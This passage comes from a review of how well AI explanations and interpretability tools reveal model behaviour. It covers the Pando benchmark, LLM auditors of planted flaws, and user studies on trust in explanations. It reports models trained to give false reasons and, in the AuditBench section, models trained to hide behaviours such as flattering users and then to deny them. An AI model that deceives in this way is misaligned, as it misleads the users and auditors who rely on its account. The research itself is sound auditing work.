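*Pando* applies this approach to language models that can also give reasons. The researchers trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to answer yes or no on whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request to an AI system breaks the system's rules. Each input has ten fields, such as a car's price and colour. Each copy learned its own random decision tree from 100,000 examples, and the researchers kept only copies that followed their tree on more than 95% of new inputs. The trees use one field at depth one and four at depth four.

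A third of the models also learned to give true reasons, such as "yes, because logging = Off". Another third learned to give false reasons, taken from a second tree that shared no fields with the real one. Their decisions still followed the real tree. The rest learned no explanations.

An agent then had to predict each model's decisions. It saw ten random inputs with the model's answers. In some versions it also saw the model's explanations or the output of one tool that reads the model's internals, and nothing else differed between versions. GPT-5.1 wrote down a rule that seemed to fit, and GPT-4.1 applied that rule to 90 other inputs.

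The explanations had to be controlled because they limit how much a tool can add. Let $D$ be the ten examples, $V$ the model's explanations, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's answer to it. For the best possible predictor, the researchers proved that

$$\text{gain in accuracy from } W \leq \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

Here $I$ is the information the tool gives about the answer beyond what the examples, explanations and new input provide. If the explanations reveal the whole rule, $I$ is zero and no tool can help. If $I$ is 0.02, a tool can add at most 10 percentage points.

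The table shows how many of the new decisions the agent predicted correctly. The last row shows the results for a program that uses no LLM. The figures have a margin of error of about two points.

| Information besides the ten examples | No explanations learned | Truthful explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
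| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| Vote among trees | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

Truthful explanations raised accuracy by almost 9 points over examples alone. The gain might have been larger if the researchers had not cut the explanations off after ten tokens, which is probably too short for the conditions of a deep tree. False explanations lowered accuracy by about 2 points, which could be chance. But they clearly influenced the agent, because its rules named fields from the false explanations 21.8% of the time, compared with 15.2% expected by chance.

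When explanations were absent or false, gradients and relevance patching, a refined version of gradients, added about 3 to 5 points over examples alone. The other tools stayed within about 2 points of that baseline. The logit lens translates the model's internal vectors into vocabulary words, a sparse autoencoder splits them into features with short descriptions, and circuit tracing follows how such features influence one another from the input to the answer.

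Deeper rules were much harder to predict. For models without explanations, accuracy from examples alone fell from 94.4% at depth one to 57.2% at depth four, where guessing gets about 50%. No method in the table exceeded 61% at that depth. The shortage of examples explains part of this. A complete tree of depth four has 16 leaves, so ten examples leave at least six unseen, and an agent that knew all four fields would still have to guess at those leaves. Relevance patching raised the agent's F1 score for naming the right fields at depth four from 34% to 57%, but the agent also needed the thresholds.

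### What the internal readouts picked up

The less useful tools mostly showed what was in the input, not what affected the decision. For example, a sparse autoencoder may have a feature that is active whenever the text mentions a BMW, even if the model's rule ignores the brand.

The researchers measured this with the importance scores that each tool gave to the fields in the car example. For the logit lens, which field was being scored explained 47% of the variation in scores, and whether that field was in the rule explained only another 2%. For relevance patching, the figures were 3% and 56%. An auditor using the logit lens on the invented lender could therefore learn that the model had registered the district, but not whether the district affected the decision.

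To see whether better use of the tools would help, the researchers had Claude Code, an AI coding agent, spend about 25 hours trying to improve the predicting agent. Claude Code tested 78 versions. It tried using attention weights as a signal but discarded them because they lowered accuracy. This is weak evidence against attention weights, because it was one program's attempt with small models. On new car models without explanations, the final version reached 82.7%, compared with 80.7% for relevance patching.

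Claude Code once proposed changing input values to see how the answers changed, but the benchmark's rules forbade this. *Pando* therefore doesn't test counterfactuals, though they could have helped a great deal. Ten random applications to the invented lender have only a 17% chance of including one from district B with an income from 40 up to 55, but an auditor who can edit applications can create one.

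### A vote among trees

The program in the table's last row is given only the ten examples and the fact that the hidden rule is a tree. It generates 200,000 random trees of depths one to four and discards every tree that contradicts any of the ten answers. The remaining trees vote on each new input. If fewer than five remain, the program always predicts whichever answer is more common among the ten examples.

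Suppose the lender's model has refused applicants with incomes of 30 in district A and 45 in district B, and approved applicants with incomes of 50 in A and 60 in B. The program discards a tree that approves every income of at least 40, because it contradicts the second refusal. Three trees that fit all four answers are the lender's real rule, a tree that approves every income of at least 48, and a tree with thresholds of 45 in A and 50 in B. For an applicant from A with an income of 46, the first and third would vote to approve, which is correct, and the second would vote to refuse. With so few examples, many other trees would also survive and vote.

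This program never reads explanations, so false ones could not mislead it. It scored slightly higher on the models that gave false explanations (78.5%) than on the others, but those were different models with different trees, and the differences in score could be due to chance. It also did better than most tools that read the model's internals, but it relied on the model following a small tree over ten known fields, which an auditor of a real LLM could not assume.

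### An LLM as the auditor

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested whether an LLM can find planted flaws by itself. The audited models were ordinary statistical models, not LLMs, and used 25 facts about a stroke patient to predict either death or the combined outcome of death or dependency within six months. The auditor, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could send invented patients to each model and read the predictions, but could not see inside the models.

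The researchers trained four types of model for each outcome, from logistic regression to a neural network, on data from a large stroke trial. This gave them eight clean models. They then made three flawed copies of each by adding an error $\delta(x)$ to its prediction $f(x)$:

$$f'(x) = f(x) + \delta(x)$$

Predictions are in log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$ for a probability $p$. One copy of each model subtracted 1 from the log-odds for a subgroup, such as women who had lost half their field of vision. This turns a predicted risk of 50% into 27%. In another copy, the log-odds jumped up or down by 1 at an arbitrary point, such as a blood pressure of 159. The third copy reversed an established risk factor by subtracting twice its effect. For example, if drowsiness raised the log-odds by 0.8, the flaw subtracted 1.6, so drowsiness lowered them by 0.8 instead.

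GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times, usually with about a dozen rounds of queries. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs on flawed models and listed it first in 68 of those. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the result is better counted as 23 of 24 flaws found. It missed the smallest reversal, of a factor whose original effect was only 0.29.

GPT-6 Astra also wrote a surrogate formula for each model. These formulas accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the models' predictions on average, compared with 95.9% for formulas the researchers fitted for comparison. However, GPT-6 Astra's formulas typically had 128 terms, compared with 42 in the researchers', so few doctors could use them to understand a prediction.

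Liu and Yang wrote a program to search for the three kinds of planted flaw, and it found all 24. They gave the program a list of established risk factors, whereas GPT-6 Astra had to rely on its own knowledge of them. The LLM's instructions also named the three kinds of flaw, but didn't mention that anyone had planted them. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well an LLM finds unexpected kinds of flaw, which is where it would be most useful. If an auditor can describe a flaw in advance, such as different thresholds in two districts, a short program that tests for it may be enough.

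### False alarms

GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Before the audits, Liu and Yang had set a rule for checking reports against the models. For example, a reported jump in risk passed if the average prediction really changed by at least 0.25 in log-odds at that point. Of 1,089 reports that the program could check, 655 (60%) failed. The researchers later sorted these failures by cause:

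| Result of the check | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Present in the model, but too small to pass | 412 | 38% |
| True for at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 | 7% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

Most failed reports were therefore not invented. The small effects were nearly all steps in tree-based models, whose predictions always change in steps. Their median size was 0.15, enough to raise a risk from 50% to 54%.

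Clean models got more reports than flawed ones, with an average of 17.3 against 10.0. GPT-6 Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models. If one model in twenty has a serious flaw, a report of at least one problem raises the chance that the model has one from 5% to less than 6%. Checking only the first problem on each list helps. That problem passed the check in 6 of the 24 runs on clean models and in at least 68 of the 72 on flawed ones, so a pass would raise the chance from 5% to about 17%.

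These figures count every report about a clean model, one in which the researchers planted nothing, as a false alarm. This may be too harsh, because models trained on data from real patients can have flaws of their own.

A stricter check would remove more trivial reports, but it could also remove real biases. In the loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, mentioning a minority religion raised an LLM's approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. Near an approval rate of 50%, that is about 0.15 in log-odds, so this rule would have excluded it as too small.

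Heat maps can produce false alarms too. In the X-ray experiment, Adebayo and colleagues also trained models that did not use the hospital tag, and heat maps of these models often highlighted the tag anyway. Without these models for comparison, the highlighted tag would have looked like a successful detection. Tests of explanation methods therefore need models without the flaw as well as models with it.

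### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

How researchers plant a flaw can determine which tools find it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents that described it. All then received weaker or stronger training not to admit it. An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 could make ten guesses about each model's behaviour.

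With ordinary conversation alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which needed only black-box access, raised the success rate to 58.0% by having another LLM write many openings for the model to continue as plain text. With this tool, the rate was above 80% on models trained with documents. On models trained with conversations, the gain was modest and largely disappeared after the stronger training against confessing. Tools that read or changed the model's internals helped on the document-trained models with the weaker training, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Testing only those models would have made such tools look much better.

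Karvonen and colleagues used behaviour that nobody had planted to test three tools that read a model's internals. In one case, a flaw that few researchers would think to plant, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random number function in 26 of 30 answers. After they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in only 1 of 30.

Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. All three tools had helped auditors find planted behaviours in earlier studies, but none improved these predictions. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better with the tools. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely a connection between them. For one tool, a judge found an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. Most readouts in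 *Pando* had the same weakness, since they showed which fields were present but not which ones mattered.

The tools may have failed for reasons other than the behaviour being natural. Auditors in the earlier studies had to discover a hidden behaviour, while the predictor here already had the conversation and a specific edit, so a tool had less to add. Still, planted flaws tend to be easier to find. They are often large, and researchers usually plant one at a time and know what kind it is. A biased lender might instead respond slightly to an address, a name and a writing style, which tend to occur together. Someone with something to hide can also manipulate explanations to look harmless.

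A method that misses a large planted flaw is therefore unlikely to find a small natural one, but a method that finds a planted flaw may still miss natural ones. Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before any real audit, developers train models that must rely on a known feature and check that the explanation method highlights it. Planting flaws of several sizes would also show how small a bias the method can detect. If an auditor of the lender's model then found no difference between the districts, they could at least say how large a difference they would have noticed.

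## What users understand and what they miss

Tests with planted flaws show whether an explanation contains evidence of a problem, but a person still has to notice it. If a letter gives the required income as 55, the refused applicant may find it clear and still not suspect that the district affected the decision.

### Four outcomes

Experiments with users measure four different outcomes:

| Outcome | How researchers measure it | Example with the lender |
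|---|---|---|
| Feeling of understanding | Ratings of clarity, satisfaction or confidence | The applicant finds the letter clear |
| Ability to predict the model | Correct predictions for new inputs | The applicant knows what the model would decide about a friend |
| Appropriate reliance | Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones | A loan officer overrules the model only when it is wrong |
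| Detection of errors or unfairness | Finding a flaw that the researchers know about | The applicant notices the role of the district |

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behavior. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines overreliance as relying on an LLM more than its abilities justify, for example by accepting a wrong answer.

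An explanation can improve one outcome and worsen another. *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which showing people how much each feature counted in a model helped them predict its behaviour but made them worse at detecting its mistakes. The evaluation of LLM Analyzer consisted mostly of ratings, which can't reveal such a trade-off on their own.

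### Regions and single points

VanNostrand and colleagues tested whether people understand a counterfactual better when it gives a range for each feature instead of a single value. They showed 252 American adults a series of refused loan applications. The model, a conventional classifier, used the incomes of the applicant and a co-applicant, the size of the loan and its term. Some participants saw one changed version of each application that the model would approve. The others saw a range for each feature, and the model was guaranteed to approve any application within those ranges.

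Participants answered 12 questions. They had to pick the change most likely to lead to approval, predict the decision on a new application, and say which feature of an approved application, if changed slightly, would be most likely to lead to rejection.

| Average score | Single points | Regions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 12 | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 25 | 13.49 | 18.33 |
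| Predictions made with high confidence, out of 4 | 1.31 | 2.17 |

The type of counterfactual had a large effect, accounting for about 47% of the variation in correct answers after controlling for how the explanation was laid out. The layout (a table, a sentence or number lines) had no clear effect on understanding, though people who saw number lines finished about two minutes sooner than those who read sentences.

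The questions account for part of the regions' advantage, because someone with a region can often find the answer by checking whether the new application lies inside it. A single point gives no certain information about any other application. Random guessing would have scored roughly four and a half. Of the 125 people who saw points, 45 said they judged an application by how close it was to the point, although a close application can still be refused. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show how much either type helped.

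People's own sense of their understanding was a weak guide. Self-rated understanding and confidence together accounted for 24% of the variation in scores.

### What readers add to an explanation

Regions can mislead too. For example, the region covering incomes from 55 to 100 in either district could suggest to the refused applicant that the district never matters. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues measured how often people draw such conclusions.

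In one study, 200 British participants read explanations of models that predicted the risk of a disease. Each person saw four kinds of explanation: a bar chart of how important each feature was overall, a map of how two features affected one person's prediction, a counterfactual, and the model itself, which was either a decision tree or an equation. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. Each explanation contained enough information to settle only one of the two.

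| Explanation | Right about what it showed | Recognised what it did not show |
|---|---|---|
| Map of two features | 85% | about 24% |
| Importance chart | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures follow from the study's regression results. With three possible answers, guessing would be right 33% of the time. People therefore did worse than chance at recognising the limits of three of the explanations, including the two that were easiest to read. People who missed the limits were also more confident than those who recognised them.

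For the counterfactual, the unsupported statement was about feature importance. "Had your glucose been 150 and your BMI 29, you would have had a low risk" does not show that glucose and BMI were the most important features. They may only have been the easiest to change under the chosen distance measure. Similarly, a letter that mentions only income could lead the refused applicant to believe income was the main reason and the district was irrelevant. Xuan and colleagues suggest stating an explanation's limits explicitly. The lender could add that the letter doesn't show whether other details on the form affected the decision, but the experiment didn't test whether people would take notice of such a warning.

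The models in this study were simple enough for the explanations to be exactly right. The misunderstandings therefore came from the readers, and a more faithful explanation method would not have prevented them.

### Predicting an LLM from its own explanations

An LLM's explanation of its own answer has no such guarantee of accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Pingjun Hong and Benjamin Roth asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. The volunteers saw a question with the model's answer, then a changed version of the question. For example, "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might become "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?" They predicted the answer to the changed version first without the model's explanation of its original answer, then with it.

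The explanations made people much more confident in their predictions, raising average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, and chance could easily produce a gain of that size. The GloVE user study found a similar mismatch between how useful people rated the explanations and how well they predicted a classifier's output.

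The volunteers' comments suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion that also applied to the new question, but not when the new question changed a condition the explanation hadn't mentioned. Some volunteers switched from a right prediction to a wrong one because the explanation included a plausible detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer.

Hong and Roth also had two LLMs make the predictions. Explanations raised the weaker one's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15. The LLMs could decline to answer, so some of that gain may come from attempting more questions. On the questions that people also answered, an LLM's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. Experiments in which one LLM's explanations help another predict the first one's answers, as in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, are therefore weak evidence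 that the same explanations would help people.

### How large a tree can people follow?

A small decision tree shows its whole rule, so its decisions should be easy to predict. In an experiment with 231 people, *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) found that people predicted a software agent's actions better from a tree than from a written description, but preferred to use the description. People with more computer science experience viewed trees more favourably.

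Even very small trees put some people off. *EUCA* (2021) showed lay users a tree with two features and two levels. Some thought it was the most logical explanation, but one compared it to a computer program. Several wanted to see their own position marked on the tree. In the experiment by Xuan and colleagues, the tree used only three features, yet people were right about what it showed only about half the time. Most of them knew little or nothing about machine learning.

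Researchers generally agree that a tree's size affects how easily people can interpret it. According to *Literati* (2026), this depends heavily on the length of the tree's paths and the number of leaves. *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023) takes its limit of five to nine conditions from earlier work by Feldman. There is little direct evidence for a particular limit. In *Interactive Summarization and Exploration of Top Aggregate Query Answers* (2018), people sorted database records using trees, one of them seven levels deep. They picked out the top records well with the tree in front of them, but much worse from memory. That result concerns how well people remember a tree, whereas a loan officer could look at the tree while working.

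The limit also depends on what the reader wants to know. A tree with 15 questions may use only four for any one applicant, so a display could highlight that path and hide the rest. The refused applicant's path would show that district was one of the questions. But the applicant would have to see the hidden branch to learn that the same income was enough in district A.

### Heat maps

A heat map is easier to take in than a tree because it only marks parts of the input. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) tested what people learn from such maps. They divided 180 students into nine groups and showed them how an image classifier had labelled photographs of birds. Five groups also saw heat maps, made by a different method for each group, three saw other kinds of explanation, and the last saw only the predictions.

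The students then had to judge which images the classifier would get right. Those who had seen heat maps did not do significantly better than those without explanations. Students who saw counterfactual images, or learned which concepts mattered to the classifier, did better than the heat-map groups. They were also more satisfied, rating the usefulness of their explanations at more than 7 on a scale from 0 to 9, while the ratings for heat maps were around 2.

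The five methods were LIME, layer-wise relevance propagation and three other ways of marking important areas of an image. Despite the paper's title, none displayed attention weights from a transformer, so the experiment is evidence about heat maps as a format. With about 20 students per group, it could also have missed a moderate benefit. Still, the result makes sense, because a map that marks a bird's wing doesn't show how the wing affected the classifier's output.

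### Accepting wrong answers

LLM users see written justifications more often than heat maps. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested how such justifications affect reliance. Each of the 308 American participants answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Most people in a pilot study had got these questions wrong. Participants saw answers from a fictional LLM, half of which were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

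The last column averages people's accuracy over the LLM's right and wrong answers:

| Shown with the answer | Agreed when the LLM was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people agree with the LLM more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more often with right answers and less often with wrong ones, even though participants clicked on a link only about a quarter of the time. Some said they changed their answer when the linked page contradicted the LLM.

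Which kind of help is better depends on how often the LLM is wrong. Let $r$ be the share of its answers that are right, $a$ the rate at which people accept right answers and $b$ the rate at which they accept wrong ones. On yes-or-no questions, their accuracy is

$$r\,a + (1-r)(1-b)$$

When the LLM is right half the time ($r = 0.5$), sources alone lead to higher accuracy than explanations alone. If the acceptance rates stayed the same and the LLM were right 90% of the time, explanations would lead to higher accuracy, 72% against 69% for sources. The two would be equal if the LLM were right about 75% of the time. An experiment in which half the answers are wrong therefore makes persuasive explanations look worse than they would with a more accurate model. But if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, as it may in medicine, sources could still be better.

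People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction than when it was consistent. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers were contradictory. One of them included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

### When users cannot check

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) made checking much harder. They gave 125 people with a high-school education problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, of which four were wrong, and earned a bonus for correct judgements. There were 25 people in each of five groups:

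| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The paper concludes that the model's reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is correct. The table doesn't support this for wrong answers, because people accepted them equally often with the full reasoning and with no explanation. People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments on both sides. However, each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the standard error of a difference between two groups is about 7 percentage points, and the apparent benefit is no larger than that.

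The ratings show more clearly that a feeling of understanding can mislead. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted more of the answers (87%, compared with 36% when they found it unhelpful) but judged fewer correctly (56%, compared with 67%). They were least likely to rate the real reasoning helpful for showing how the AI had reached its answer (56.5%). They were most likely to give that rating to an argument written afterwards by a different model, which had no part in reaching the answer (83%).

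The results of Kim and colleagues and those of Palod and colleagues are easier to reconcile given what people could compare an explanation with. A linked page or a visible contradiction helped people reject wrong answers. Readers who can't do the physics have little to compare with an argument for an answer to a physics problem. Adding an argument against the answer gives them a comparison, but they still have to judge which side is right.

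Feedback gives people another way to check. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a consistently unhelpful LLM persuaded people 61% of the time when they were unsure of their own answers. The rate fell to 21% among people who were already very confident and were also told that the LLM was consistently unhelpful. A refused loan applicant has neither this confidence nor this feedback, because they can't tell what the right decision was and see only one decision.

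### Finding flaws in written reasoning

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested which errors people notice when they read a model's reasoning (*Critical or Compliant?*). They planted flaws in explanations of moral judgements about a picture and a short text. Each of 800 participants read one explanation, said whether it contained an error, and rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed with the judgement and how much they would trust the system.

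| Planted flaw | Said there was an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Here too, people did better when they had something to check against. They could find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, and an invented detail by looking at the picture. To notice a missing step, they had to work out what the explanation should have contained. Park and colleagues found that missing steps were also the most common flaw in the ordinary reasoning of six models. An explanation of a loan refusal that leaves out the district has this flaw.

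These rates may be higher than in everyday use, because the researchers explicitly asked about errors. A confident tone, with phrases such as "without doubt", reduced people's odds of reporting an error by about 39% compared with a neutral tone. It had no clear effect on agreement or trust.

People who agreed with a judgement were also less likely to report an error in the reasoning. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that agreement makes readers less critical. The effect could also run the other way, because finding an error gives readers a reason to disagree.

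### Judging whether a model is fair

Accurate details in an explanation can hide a model's unfairness as effectively as a missing step. For *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted every Black man would fail the American bar exam and everyone else would pass. They asked 83 people to review eight candidates and predict their results. One group saw each candidate's profile, the model's prediction and some background on the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. A third saw all this plus charts comparing the candidate with others and profiles of similar candidates.

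All the added information was accurate, but none of it showed how the model decided. Predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time, so the 93.7% accuracy reported in the statistics was less impressive than it sounds. The profiles of similar candidates gave their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which made the pattern harder to see.

People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other groups. Their trust scores were about 50% higher than those of the group with the least information. In that group, 43% mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, a higher share than in either group that saw more. Nobody worked out the model's rule. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly between the groups.

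Satisfaction is a poor test of an explanation meant to reveal bias, because the people who saw everything in this experiment were the most satisfied. If the lender sent the refused applicant a long report with accurate charts of incomes and job tenure, the applicant might be less likely to ask about the district.

People seem more alert to a bias when it works against them. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024) found that people's average rating of a model's fairness did not reliably depend on whether the model treated groups equally. Only people whose own group was disadvantaged rated the unequal model as less fair.

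Highlighted words can help if people know what to look for. In a small experiment for *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), six people read 48 online comments that a model had classified as toxic or harmless. They used highlights from several methods to rate how much the model seemed to rely on race for each comment. The researchers compared these ratings with how much the model's confidence changed when they swapped the racial group mentioned in the comment.

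The correlation was 0.43 for highlights based on removing each word and 0.40 for attention weights. It was only 0.12 for a gradient-based method, even though readers found its highlights the easiest to interpret. Attention weights were the hardest to interpret. Highlights worked better when they showed only how much a word mattered, not whether it counted for or against the label. With six readers, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

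The result for attention weights may not carry over to LLMs. Half the comments came from BERT and half from Qwen3-4B, a small LLM. When a program used the attention on racial terms to predict unfairness, the correlation was 0.62 for BERT but only 0.14 for Qwen. BERT may therefore account for most of the human readers' success.

The readers also knew to look for racial bias. People may do much worse if nobody tells them which cue to suspect, as happened in the experiment by Adebayo and colleagues with dog-breed classifiers.

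In *NoMatterXAI* (2024), crowd workers compared pairs of text classifiers using explanations built from edits that changed a text's wording but not the classifier's answer. They identified the classifier with less gender bias more often than they would have by guessing.
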